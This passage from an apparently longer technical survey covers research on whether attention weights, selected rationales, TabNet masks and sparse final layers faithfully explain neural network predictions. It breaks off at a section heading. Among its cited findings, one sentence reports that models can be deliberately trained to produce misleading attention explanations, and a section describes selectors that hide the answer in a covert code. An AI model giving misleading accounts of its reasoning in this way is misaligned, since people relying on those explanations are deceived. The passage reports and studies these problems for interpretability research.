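Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the low correlations but reject the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from alternative weights. Their first objection is that a trained component computes the attention weights, and the rest of the network has learned to work with that component. Replacing the weights directly, separately for each text, produces combinations that the network might never generate. To show that the alternative weights offer a competing explanation, a critic should train a network that computes them.

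They also argue that attention may explain a prediction even if another explanation exists. For example, a review can contain two damning sentences, either of which would justify a negative verdict. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this reply and answered that the network should highlight both sentences, though they allowed that others might accept a single sufficient one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a network finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. In the first test, they trained the network with equal weights on every word to see whether it needed attention. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Attention mattered more for the medical records,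 as the first two rows of the table show.

| Network | Source of weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent | Equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word | Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | Learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | Frozen, from recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
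| Word by word | Frozen, from adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Next, they trained eight copies of the network from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary from run to run. On short film reviews, the copies produced similar weights. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that the very different ones Jain and Wallace found are less surprising. A doctor should therefore not read a heatmap from one training run as a fact about the disease. The heatmap could still be faithful to the network that produced it, since two networks may reach the same answer in different ways.

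In the frozen-weight test, a simple network that sees each word in isolation was given the recurrent network's attention weights, which were kept fixed. It performed better with these weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. The recurrent network's attention had therefore picked out words that are informative even without their context.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete network that imitates the original's outputs while computing different attention weights. It minimises

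difference between outputs − λ × difference between attention weights

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different weights. Because the same parameters have to work for every text, this is much harder than adjusting each text by hand. On the diabetes task, the adversary kept its F1 of 0.775 at a moderate divergence of 0.41, but F1 fell to 0.690 when the divergence reached 0.65. On long film reviews, however, the adversary reached a divergence of 0.62, close to the maximum, and still scored 0.905.

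Because the adversary's weights mostly failed in the frozen-weight test (last row of the table), Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful that an adversary can't easily imitate. They are right about which words are useful for the task, but the same result is also evidence against treating attention weights as explanations. On long reviews, the adversary predicted as well as the original network while its attention weights pointed to words of little use in isolation, so anyone who read those weights as the reason for its predictions would have been misled. A good score in the frozen-weight test shows that the highlighted words contain relevant evidence, but it doesn't show that the recurrent network relied on them.

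The two results are compatible. For recurrent encoders, Jain and Wallace are right that the weights often do not determine the prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm this with properly trained networks. The objection is much weaker for encoders that keep words separate and for tasks where a few words determine the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that ordinary training usually produces informative weights, and that a plausible explanation may be enough for some purposes. They too advise caution to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in the weights.

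*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that models can also be deliberately trained to produce misleading attention weights. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, found that even ordinary training can produce attention networks that are accurate but not interpretable.

### Keeping the hidden states apart

If similar hidden states are the problem, a designer can try to make them different. Mohankumar and colleagues built two versions of the LSTM to do this. Their Orthogonal LSTM removes from each new state ĥₜ the part that points in the same direction as the sum s of all the earlier states:

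hₜ = ĥₜ − ((ĥₜ·s) ÷ (s·s)) s

Mohankumar and colleagues' Diversity LSTM doesn't change the network's equations. It adds λ × conicity to the training loss, so the network can still keep its states similar when doing so lowers the rest of the loss by more than the added penalty. They describe both versions as comparable in accuracy to the ordinary LSTM. The figures below are percentages.

| Task | Ordinary | Diversity | Orthogonal |
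|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 |
| Long film reviews | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 78.23 | 76.96 | 76.46 |
| Artificial questions needing two facts | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 |

"Comparable" is a fair description of accuracy on most of the 14 datasets. The Diversity LSTM lost accuracy on nine of them, but by less than two points on seven of those nine. On the CNN questions, the two versions lost 4.9 and 8.8 points. A network without any context scored only 37.4% on that task, so mixing information across positions probably helps on it. Accuracy rose by a large margin on one artificial task, so separating the states does not always reduce accuracy.

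Attention weights became more faithful in the Diversity LSTM, which pushes hidden states apart. When hidden states were deleted in order of attention, it took fewer deletions to change a decision, and shuffling the weights now changed the output substantially. On Yelp reviews, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79, and the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. But on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Pushing hidden states apart also doesn't guarantee that each describes its own word. For example, the state at "garden" can point in a new direction and still contain information about "Sandra" from earlier in the sentence.

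Fifteen annotators compared heatmaps from the ordinary and Diversity LSTMs and preferred those from the Diversity LSTM in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the task. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is evidence of plausibility. Even plausible maps may be of little practical help. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied tasks where attention weights correlate with importance, and still found in experiments with people that the maps were unsuitable for increasing trust in and reliance on the model.

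### Direction, values and depth in transformers

The debate had produced a vast literature by 2022, when Bibal, Cardon and colleagues complained in *Is Attention Explanation?* that researchers in its different branches hardly communicated. By then, most researchers had moved from recurrent networks to transformers, where a heatmap is even harder to read because each of the many attention layers mixes information across positions again.

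Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, examined a weakness that transformers share with the pathology networks: the most highlighted input may count against the prediction. Their test takes the input x* with the largest explanation weight, removes it and computes

ΔC = confidence with x* − confidence without x*

If the explanation presents x* as support but confidence rises without it, ΔC is negative and the explanation has failed. Liu and colleagues ran this test on text networks with recurrent or convolutional encoders and on networks that answer questions about photographs, including two transformers.

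Raw attention had a failure rate of 31% on Yelp reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about photographs. Multiplying each weight by its gradient lowered the rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Two intermediate versions of the method show two reasons for this improvement. On Yelp, keeping the most attended input but using the gradient to decide its direction lowered the failure rate from 31% to 16%. Using the size of the gradient to choose a different input, while still assuming that it supports the prediction, lowered the rate to 15%. The full product corrects both the choice and the direction. Raw attention therefore often highlighted the wrong input, and it also did not show whether an input supported or opposed the prediction.

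Measures such as sufficiency average over many inputs, so they largely missed these failures. The failures also became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers. Multiplying the attention weights by the gradient helps, but the result then depends on the rest of the network, so a person can no longer read the attention layer directly.

Another complication is that in transformers, a word with a small attention weight can contribute more to the attention layer's output than a word with a large one. The layer multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results, so the contribution depends on the vector's length as well as the weight. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 1.

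Attention rollout, a popular method, tries to follow information through the whole network by multiplying together the tables of attention weights from successive layers. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues object that rollout still ignores the value vectors, the processing between attention layers and the connections that carry information around those layers. They also cite earlier evidence that transformers can work surprisingly well when fixed patterns replace the learned attention weights.

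You et al. used BERT, a 12-layer transformer, on short and long film reviews to study methods that divide the output score among the inputs by working backwards layer by layer. One method passes the score back only through the value vectors and treats the attention weights as constants. Another also assigns part of the score to the weights and the calculation that produced them. Neither relies on attention weights alone. The first method agreed better with leave-one-out scores, and treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers. The second does better on tests that add or remove many inputs in order of importance, so which method ranks higher depends on how faithfulness is defined.

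*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a language model with prompts that forbade a particular word, which the model sometimes used anyway. Among the prompts where the word was most tempting, the model's average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Its average attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. A reader could not have told failures from successes by looking at overall attention, though the averages could hide a difference in a few specialised parts of the attention layers. The paper aptly describes attention as a "routing" signal, because the weights record where a layer takes information from, while later layers determine what happens to that information.

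### Attention maps in pathology

Pathologists still receive attention maps as evidence. Ilse and colleagues had concluded that attention weights could produce a "reliable heatmap", and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, still lists highlighting "decision-driving patches" among attention's strengths. *FOCUS* (2026) presents a model for examining brain and spinal tissue during surgery and uses attention maps to check whether medically meaningful regions supported the model's predictions.

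The broadest test so far gives reason to doubt that attention maps explain a network's predictions. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, ran deletion tests on nine types of network and nine datasets of tissue slides. Keeping only the most attended patches lowered F1, averaged over the classes, by 0.078, so on average those patches were not enough to reproduce the networks' performance. Removing them and keeping the rest changed F1 by only 0.033, so on average they were not essential to it either.

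The second result also has an innocent explanation. On one dataset, Li and Su searched for small groups of patches that were each enough to preserve a network's prediction. With groups of eight patches, 73% of slides had at least two such groups with no patch in common, so removing one group can leave enough evidence in another. A single heatmap doesn't show this redundancy, which illustrates Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that a prediction can have multiple explanations.

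The same experiment also shows that attention selects patches much better than chance. Keeping only eight patches lowered the prediction score by 0.176 when they were chosen at random, by 0.077 when they were the most attended, and by 0.018 when the search had selected them. A heatmap is a reasonable place for a pathologist to start looking, but it often misses an equally small set of patches that better preserves the prediction.

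Li and Su's proposed remedy is to train the network to select its evidence. They add a component that keeps roughly 5% of the patches and favours those that match written descriptions such as "necrotic tumor cells". With only the selected patches, F1 was 0.722, compared with 0.640 for the most attended patches of ordinary networks. They report that performance on complete slides also rose, by an average of 0.024. The method requires a separate model that links tissue images to text.

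A simpler alternative changes how the network combines the patches. Instead of applying a classifier f to the weighted average, additive pooling applies it to each weighted patch and then adds up the results:

ordinary: logit = f(Σₖ aₖhₖ)

additive: logit = Σₖ f(aₖhₖ)

*Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) credits this design to Javed and colleagues. If f is linear, the two formulas agree apart from a constant, and the readout scores already give an exact breakdown. If f is a small neural network, a patch with a low attention weight can still contribute substantially, as *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) warns. The additive form then restores an exact positive or negative contribution for each patch. As in RETAIN, subtracting a patch's contribution doesn't give the exact prediction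 without that patch, because removing the patch would also change the weights.

Additive maps also show only where the evidence is, not what that evidence is. *SI-MIL* (2023) addresses this by training an ordinary attention network together with a second branch that computes its prediction as a weighted sum of measured tissue properties, which a pathologist can read by name. But those measurements come from another neural network that identifies cell nuclei, and *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning* points out that SI-MIL inherits that network's mistakes.

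## From soft attention to hard selection of inputs (2019 to 2021)

Softmax gives every position some weight, so readers can't tell from a heatmap of ordinary attention which words mattered a little and which didn't matter at all. One response to the experiments on attention was to make most of the weights exactly zero. A position with zero weight adds nothing to the weighted average, so it can't contribute directly to the output.

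### Sparsemax

In *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), Martins and Astudillo proposed a replacement for softmax that can return exact zeros. Sparsemax treats the scores z as a point in space and returns the nearest point p that is a valid set of weights:

sparsemax(z) = the p that minimises Σᵢ(pᵢ − zᵢ)², with every pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢpᵢ = 1

Moving a little weight from position i to position j changes the sum of squares in proportion to (pⱼ − zⱼ) − (pᵢ − zᵢ). At the minimum, no such move can help. So pᵢ − zᵢ must have the same value, −t, at every position with positive weight, and a position can have zero weight only if its score is at most t. This gives

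pᵢ = max(zᵢ − t, 0)

Because the weights add up to 1, t = (sum of the k largest scores − 1) ÷ k, where k is the number of positions with nonzero weight.

For scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.3, the threshold t would be (1.7 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.23 if all three positions had nonzero weight. The third score is below that, so its weight is 0. Using only the two largest scores, t = (2.0 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and subtracting t from each gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Softmax would give all three positions some weight, about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

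A small change to a score below t doesn't change any of the weights, so that example gives training no signal about whether a higher score would have helped.

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax on 570,000 pairs of sentences, where the network had to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Test accuracy was 82.20% with sparsemax, 82.08% with softmax and 80.99% without attention, so giving some words zero weight did not reduce accuracy. The only evidence for readability was four examples. In one, the first sentence describes a boy on a camel, and the network gave weight only to "rides", "on" and "camel" when it concluded that the boy was riding an animal. The selection is plausible, but nobody had tested whether it was faithful to how the network reached its conclusion.

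### Zeros in the wrong place

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) ran such tests on recurrent networks and small transformers that classified film reviews and news posts. They first measured how many words each hidden state depends on, with a score from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has equal influence). For recurrent networks on long film reviews, the average score was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. Across all the tasks and both kinds of network, the average with sparsemax ranged from 0.46 to 0.91. So even if sparsemax keeps only three hidden states, they can depend on much of the text.

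Meister and colleagues then compared the attention weights with gradient scores, separately for the hidden states and the words. Like Jain and Wallace, they used Kendall rank correlation.

| Network and task | States, softmax | States, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, long reviews | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Recurrent, short reviews | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
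| Recurrent, news | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Transformer, long reviews | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, short reviews | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Transformer, news | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

With sparsemax, the attention weights in recurrent networks matched the importance of the hidden states almost perfectly. Much of this agreement is automatic, because a state with zero weight also has zero gradient. But the weights' agreement with the importance of the input words fell in four of the six cases and rose clearly in only one.

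Sparsemax assigns zero weights to hidden states, so a word can still affect the prediction when the state at its position gets no weight. In "The film was not good.", sparsemax could put all the weight on the state at the full stop and none on the state at "not", although deleting "not" would reverse the prediction.

Meister and colleagues go further and suggest that sparse attention may make models harder to interpret by spreading information across more hidden states. Their evidence is thin. Five of their six measurements of mixing were slightly lower with sparsemax than with softmax. They also write that importance spreads over more words as attention becomes sparser, but the correlations they report are negative, which would mean the opposite. They call the work preliminary and note that Treviso and Martins found that sparsity helped on a different measure. The safer conclusion is that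 sparse weights over mixed hidden states are not reliably easier to interpret than dense ones.

### Selecting the words first

The obvious remedy is to apply the zeros to the words, before the network that makes the prediction can mix them. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola had already built such a system in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). One network, the selector, reads the whole text and marks each word t with zₜ = 1 (keep) or zₜ = 0 (drop). A second network, the predictor, receives only the words that the selector kept, which Lei and colleagues call the rationale. No person marks the right words for training. The two networks learn together by minimising the average of

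(prediction − correct value)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The λ₁ term penalises every word kept, and the λ₂ term penalises every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, typical of the values they used, the penalty is 0.0009 + 0.0012 = 0.0021 for a three-word phrase in the middle of a text and 0.0009 + 0.0036 = 0.0045 for three isolated words. The difference is large enough to matter, since the mean squared error of their best full-text network was only 0.0087.

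The selector either keeps or drops each word, so ordinary backpropagation can't compute how a slight change to the selector would alter the prediction. Lei and colleagues instead randomly sampled selections using the selector's probabilities and trained it to make those with lower loss more likely.

They tested the system on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. It kept 14%, 7% and 7% of the words for the three ratings, and its error came close to that of the full-text network. For appearance, 96.3% of the kept words were in sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 80.6% for words chosen by attention weight. On a second task, finding similar questions in a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, the retrieval score rose from 53.0 with the full body of the question to 54.6 with a selection of 11.6% of the words. Question bodies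 contain a lot of irrelevant detail, and the titles alone, which people had written as summaries, scored 60.0.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, made the selector easier to train. Their method, HardKuma, gives each word a gate between 0 and 1 that often lands exactly on one of the two ends:

1. The selector computes two positive numbers, a and b, for each word.
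2. A random number u between 0 and 1 becomes k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
3. The method stretches the range slightly, for example with 1.2k − 0.1, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.

With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives k = 0.04, which stretches to −0.06 and is cut off to a gate of 0. Draws of 0.5 and 0.9 give gates of 0.575 and 1. For a fixed u, the gate changes smoothly with a and b unless the cut-off applies, so ordinary gradient training works. The probability of a zero also has an exact formula, so designers can set a target for the share of text selected and let training adjust the penalty until the selector meets it.

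On film reviews with five grades, HardKuma reached 45.84% accuracy with about 40% of the text. The full-text network reached 47.4%, and a version of Lei's method reached 42.22%. Bastings and colleagues describe HardKuma as matching full-text performance at that length, which is true of their validation data but not of the test data, where it was 1.6 points behind.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided joint training. Their system, FRESH, works in three stages. First, an ordinary classifier is trained on full texts, and its attention weights or gradients are used to score each word's importance. A simple rule then keeps either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring passage of a fixed length. Finally, a new classifier is trained from scratch on these snippets alone. The scores don't have to explain the first classifier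 faithfully, because the claim of faithfulness covers only the last classifier and the snippets it received.

The table compares F1 scores, taking the better variant of each method. All of them use versions of BERT.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei's method | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
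| Clinical trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | – |
| Questions about passages | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

FRESH lost only 0.01 in F1 on long film reviews but 0.09 on short ones, where 20% of the text is three or four words. The comparison puts HardKuma at a disadvantage, because Jain and colleagues did not tune it and imposed a fixed length on its selections. Lei's method was erratic, with F1 on short reviews ranging from 0.47 to 0.84 over five random starting points, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 for FRESH.

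Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify long film reviews from the snippets alone. They were right 92% of the time with snippets from FRESH, 84% with snippets chosen at random and 99% with snippets picked by annotators. FRESH's snippets were therefore informative to people, though the score for random snippets shows how repetitive film reviews are. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't show why it selected a snippet or how the final classifier used it.

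### When the selection encodes the answer

In all these systems, a dropped word can't reach the predictor. But the selector reads the whole text, so its choice of which other words to keep can still give the predictor information about the dropped word.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a hypothetical selector that keeps only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then be right every time by checking the word's position. The selection is as short as possible and fully sufficient for the prediction, but it explains nothing. The selector could also signal the label with punctuation, keeping a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. Something similar happened in practice when a jointly trained system processed a review complaining of a cloudy beer that looked like swamp water and kept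 only a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no".

Joint training encourages such codes because they are short. Lei's cost function gives one word a smaller penalty than an informative phrase, so training favors the code if both lead to equally good predictions. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. If the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many input features as possible answers, the best solution under a penalty on length never selects more than one feature.

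In their most striking demonstration, L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together, identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel of each image. The choice of pixel can itself encode the digit, because each image has 784 pixels to choose from and there are only ten digits.

To expose the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. Because the hiding was random, the pattern of visible pixels contained no information about the digit, so EVAL-X had to learn from the pixel values. They then gave EVAL-X the pixels each method had selected.

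| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The evaluator's accuracy on L2X's selections was 11.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. This figure may be somewhat too low, because the evaluator was trained with about half the pixels visible and its training included almost no single-pixel inputs. But no single pixel's brightness could distinguish ten digits with 96% accuracy.

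Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is high, heart imaging may be the best guide to a patient's risk of dying, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the troponin value to choose between the two images and then leave troponin out of the selection, so a doctor would not learn that it mattered. On artificial data with such a feature, L2X selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases.

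### Attempts at repair

Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections, as EVAL-X does, and trains the selector to work with that predictor. A private code is then useless because the predictor never learns to use it. REAL-X selected the switch every time. Two radiologists almost always ranked its selections first for 50 chest X-rays. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 97.8% for a network that used every pixel. Part of this loss was deliberate, because the researchers chose the shortest selections that stayed within 5% of full accuracy. L2X lost less accuracy, but only because its selections contained a code.

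*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* instead adds a third network, which is trained to predict the answer from the dropped words. Training penalises the selector when this network does well. Selecting only the first or last word then fails, because all the real evidence stays among the dropped words. However, a review may repeat the same verdict many times. The selector would have to keep every repetition to leave nothing useful behind, which conflicts with keeping the selection short.

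FRESH trains its networks separately, so they can't develop a code together, but the selection can still carry hidden information. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a network to infer a system's prediction from the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without the words. On news articles with four topics, where chance is 25%, its accuracy was 41.4% for Lei's method, 42.4% for HardKuma and 35.4% for FRESH. On long film reviews, where chance is 50%, its accuracy was 69.1% for Lei's method and 54.2% for FRESH.

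As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictors used the pattern. The pattern could also have another cause, such as sports articles revealing their topic earlier than business articles do. But the result does show that giving the predictor only the highlighted words, the usual guarantee of faithfulness, doesn't rule out a code. They also describe a case without a code, in which the selector bases its classification on one phrase but passes on a different, more reasonable-looking phrase that leads the predictor to the same classification.

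Their remedy is to reverse the order. The predictor first classifies the full text, the selector then searches for words that support that decision, and a final step checks that the predictor reaches the same decision from those words alone. Accuracy can't fall, because the prediction comes from the full text. The drawback is that every word can now influence the prediction, so the highlighted words support the decision but are no longer its only possible basis.

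*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) concluded that these systems may be less interpretable than people expected, and the problem remained after the first attempts to fix it. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show that a selector can create a false link between words and answers even when the original data contain none, and they propose another correction. Small models are still hard to train because the selector needs a good predictor to learn from and the predictor needs good selections. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) addresses this by having a small system learn from the selections and predictions of a larger one.

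### TabNet: selecting columns in several steps

Tables are a natural place to select inputs, since a column such as "age" already has a meaning. In *TabNet* (2019), Arik and Pfister used sparsemax to choose columns in a series of decision steps. Their masks apply to the columns themselves, so they avoid the trouble that Meister and colleagues found with hidden states. *Pump It Up* (2023), which uses TabNet to predict the condition of water pumps, writes the mask for step i as

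M[i] = sparsemax(P[i−1] · hᵢ(a[i−1]))

Here a[i−1] is information from the previous step, hᵢ is a small trained layer that turns it into one score per column, and P[i−1] records how much the earlier steps have used each column. A step works as follows:

1. The network multiplies each column's score by its entry in P and applies sparsemax to get the mask.
2. It multiplies the columns by the mask, which removes those with a weight of zero.
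3. A block of ordinary network layers, some of them shared between steps, processes what is left.
4. One part of the result counts towards the prediction, and the other part becomes a[i], which helps choose the next mask.
5. The network multiplies each column's entry in P by γ − M[i], where γ is a setting of at least 1.

At the end, the network sets negative values in each step's contribution to zero, adds up the contributions, and uses a linear readout to turn the sum into a prediction.

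Suppose the columns are age, income and postcode, and the first step's scores are again 1.2, 0.8 and −0.3. The first mask is (0.7, 0.3, 0). P starts at 1 for every column, so with γ = 1.3 it becomes (0.6, 1.0, 1.3). If the second step produces scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, multiplying them by P gives 0.72, 0.80 and 0.78, and the mask is about (0.29, 0.37, 0.35). Without P, it would have been about (0.67, 0.27, 0.07). The network therefore shifts weight toward columns it has used less. With γ = 1, a column that received the full weight in one step could not appear again.

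Sparsemax allows zeros but does not force the network to produce many of them, so TabNet adds a penalty to the training loss: the average over steps and examples of

−Σⱼ Mⱼ log Mⱼ

The entropy of the mask is 0 if one column has all the weight, 0.61 for the mask (0.7, 0.3, 0), and 1.10 if three columns share the weight equally. A larger coefficient on the entropy penalty produces sparser masks.

The masks show exactly which columns entered each step, but not what the layers did with them or whether a high value raised or lowered the prediction. A column can also influence a mask without appearing in it, because the network computes the first mask from all the columns. Jethani and colleagues' argument about hidden codes applies here in principle, since the masks and the layers that use them train together. Using a single network for selection and prediction, which Arik and Pfister present as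 an advantage over L2X and INVASE, does not remove the incentive to form a code.

The TabNet paper reported that its model outperformed others on a wide range of tables, which would mean that its readable masks came with no loss of performance, or even with a gain. Such a claim depends on how well the researchers tuned the competing models, and later benchmarks put more effort into tuning. *TabArena* (2025), which its maintainers keep updating, found that ensembles of decision trees were still strong contenders, but that deep networks had caught up with them when given more time and when several versions were combined. Foundation models, which train on many tables in advance and can handle a new one without further training, did best on smaller datasets.

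TabNet is no longer among the models that researchers routinely compare. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) analyses TabArena results on 51 datasets for tree ensembles such as CatBoost and XGBoost, newer networks such as RealMLP and TabM, and foundation models such as TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, but not for TabNet. This absence is weaker evidence against TabNet than a poor score would be. The analysis does include the explainable boosting machine, an additive model with no opaque layers, so a person can follow how it gets from the input columns to a prediction.

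## Sparse final layers on deep features (2021 to 2026)

Attention and word selection are both meant to show which inputs a network used. The final layer is an easier place to start because it is already a weighted sum, but its size is a problem. A common classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, computes each class's logit from 2,048 encoder outputs, or features, so its final layer has about two million weights.

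In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) keep a trained encoder unchanged and replace only the final layer with one in which most weights are zero. They aim to help designers find faults and don't promise a complete account of how the network reaches its decisions.

### Fitting the new layer

The method, called the elastic net, comes from statistics. Let X hold the features of N training examples, with each feature rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let y hold the correct outputs. For a numerical output, the new weights β and constant β₀ minimise

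(1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ [α‖β‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖β‖₂²]

The first term is the prediction error. For classification, a loss that penalizes wrong probabilities replaces it. ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ‖β‖₂² is the sum of their squares. λ sets the strength of the penalty on the weights, and α, between 0 and 1, divides that penalty between the two sums.

What each penalty does is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated. If a feature would get the weight c without any penalty, the elastic net gives it

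sign(c) × max(|c| − λα, 0) ÷ (1 + λ(1 − α))

The absolute-value penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each weight's magnitude and sets small weights to exactly zero, much as the threshold does in sparsemax. The squared penalty divides the weights by a constant, which shrinks them without removing any. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the two penalties together reduce a weight of 0.65 to 0.5 and a weight of 0.08 to 0.

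The squared penalty matters when features overlap. Suppose two features are identical. Putting a weight of 1 on one of them or 0.5 on each gives the same predictions and the same absolute-value penalty. But the sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the squared penalty favours splitting the weight. Without it, the layer could list only one of the features, with no indication that the other was equally good.

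Wong and colleagues start with a λ so large that every weight is zero, then lower it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value. Features enter the layer one after another, producing a path of layers from empty to dense. Their solver computes this path for ImageNet in about six hours. They choose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out training data is within 5% of the best.

For the class "quill", their sparse layer seemed to favour features for a feathery texture and for a glass bottle in the background. With invented numbers and two invented features, a score might look like this:

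| Feature, as a person might name it | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathery texture | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Glass bottle | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Thin curved line | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Keyboard-like grid | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

With a constant of −0.5, the logit is 1.5. The last row counts in favour of "quill" because the photograph has less of a grid than average.

Setting the bottle feature to its average value, 0, lowers the logit by exactly 0.3, because these weights, unlike RETAIN's, are the same for every input. Painting the bottle out of the photograph could have a different effect, because it could change all four feature values, and how they change depends only on the encoder.

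### Accuracy with fewer features

Wong and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and versions of BERT. They measured percentage accuracy with all of a final layer's weights, with only the largest (ten for images, five for text), and with only the rest.

| Task | Dense: all | Largest only | Rest only | Sparse: all | Largest only | Rest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
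| Ten kinds of scene | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Film-review sentiment | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |
| Insulting comments | 72.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |

The sparse layers use about 20 to 30 features per class on ImageNet instead of 2,048, and fewer than ten for toxic comments instead of BERT's 768. They lose one or two points on most of these tasks but nearly six on the scenes. A second set of comment classifiers, trained to be less biased, lost four points on toxic comments and 8.5 on threats. The gain on insults may be partly due to thresholds, since the test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless comments, while most comments in the original data are harmless.

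The remaining columns show tests of whether the features with the largest weights are sufficient and necessary. In the dense sentiment layer, the five largest weights are nearly useless alone, and the layer does just as well without them, so reading only those weights would reveal almost nothing about the classifier. The sparse layer's performance depends entirely on five features. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a layer with few features must depend on them. The dense layers may also look worse than they are. A classifier scores exactly 50.0% when it gives every comment the same label, which could happen if the constant no longer suits the reduced set of features.

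### Putting names to features

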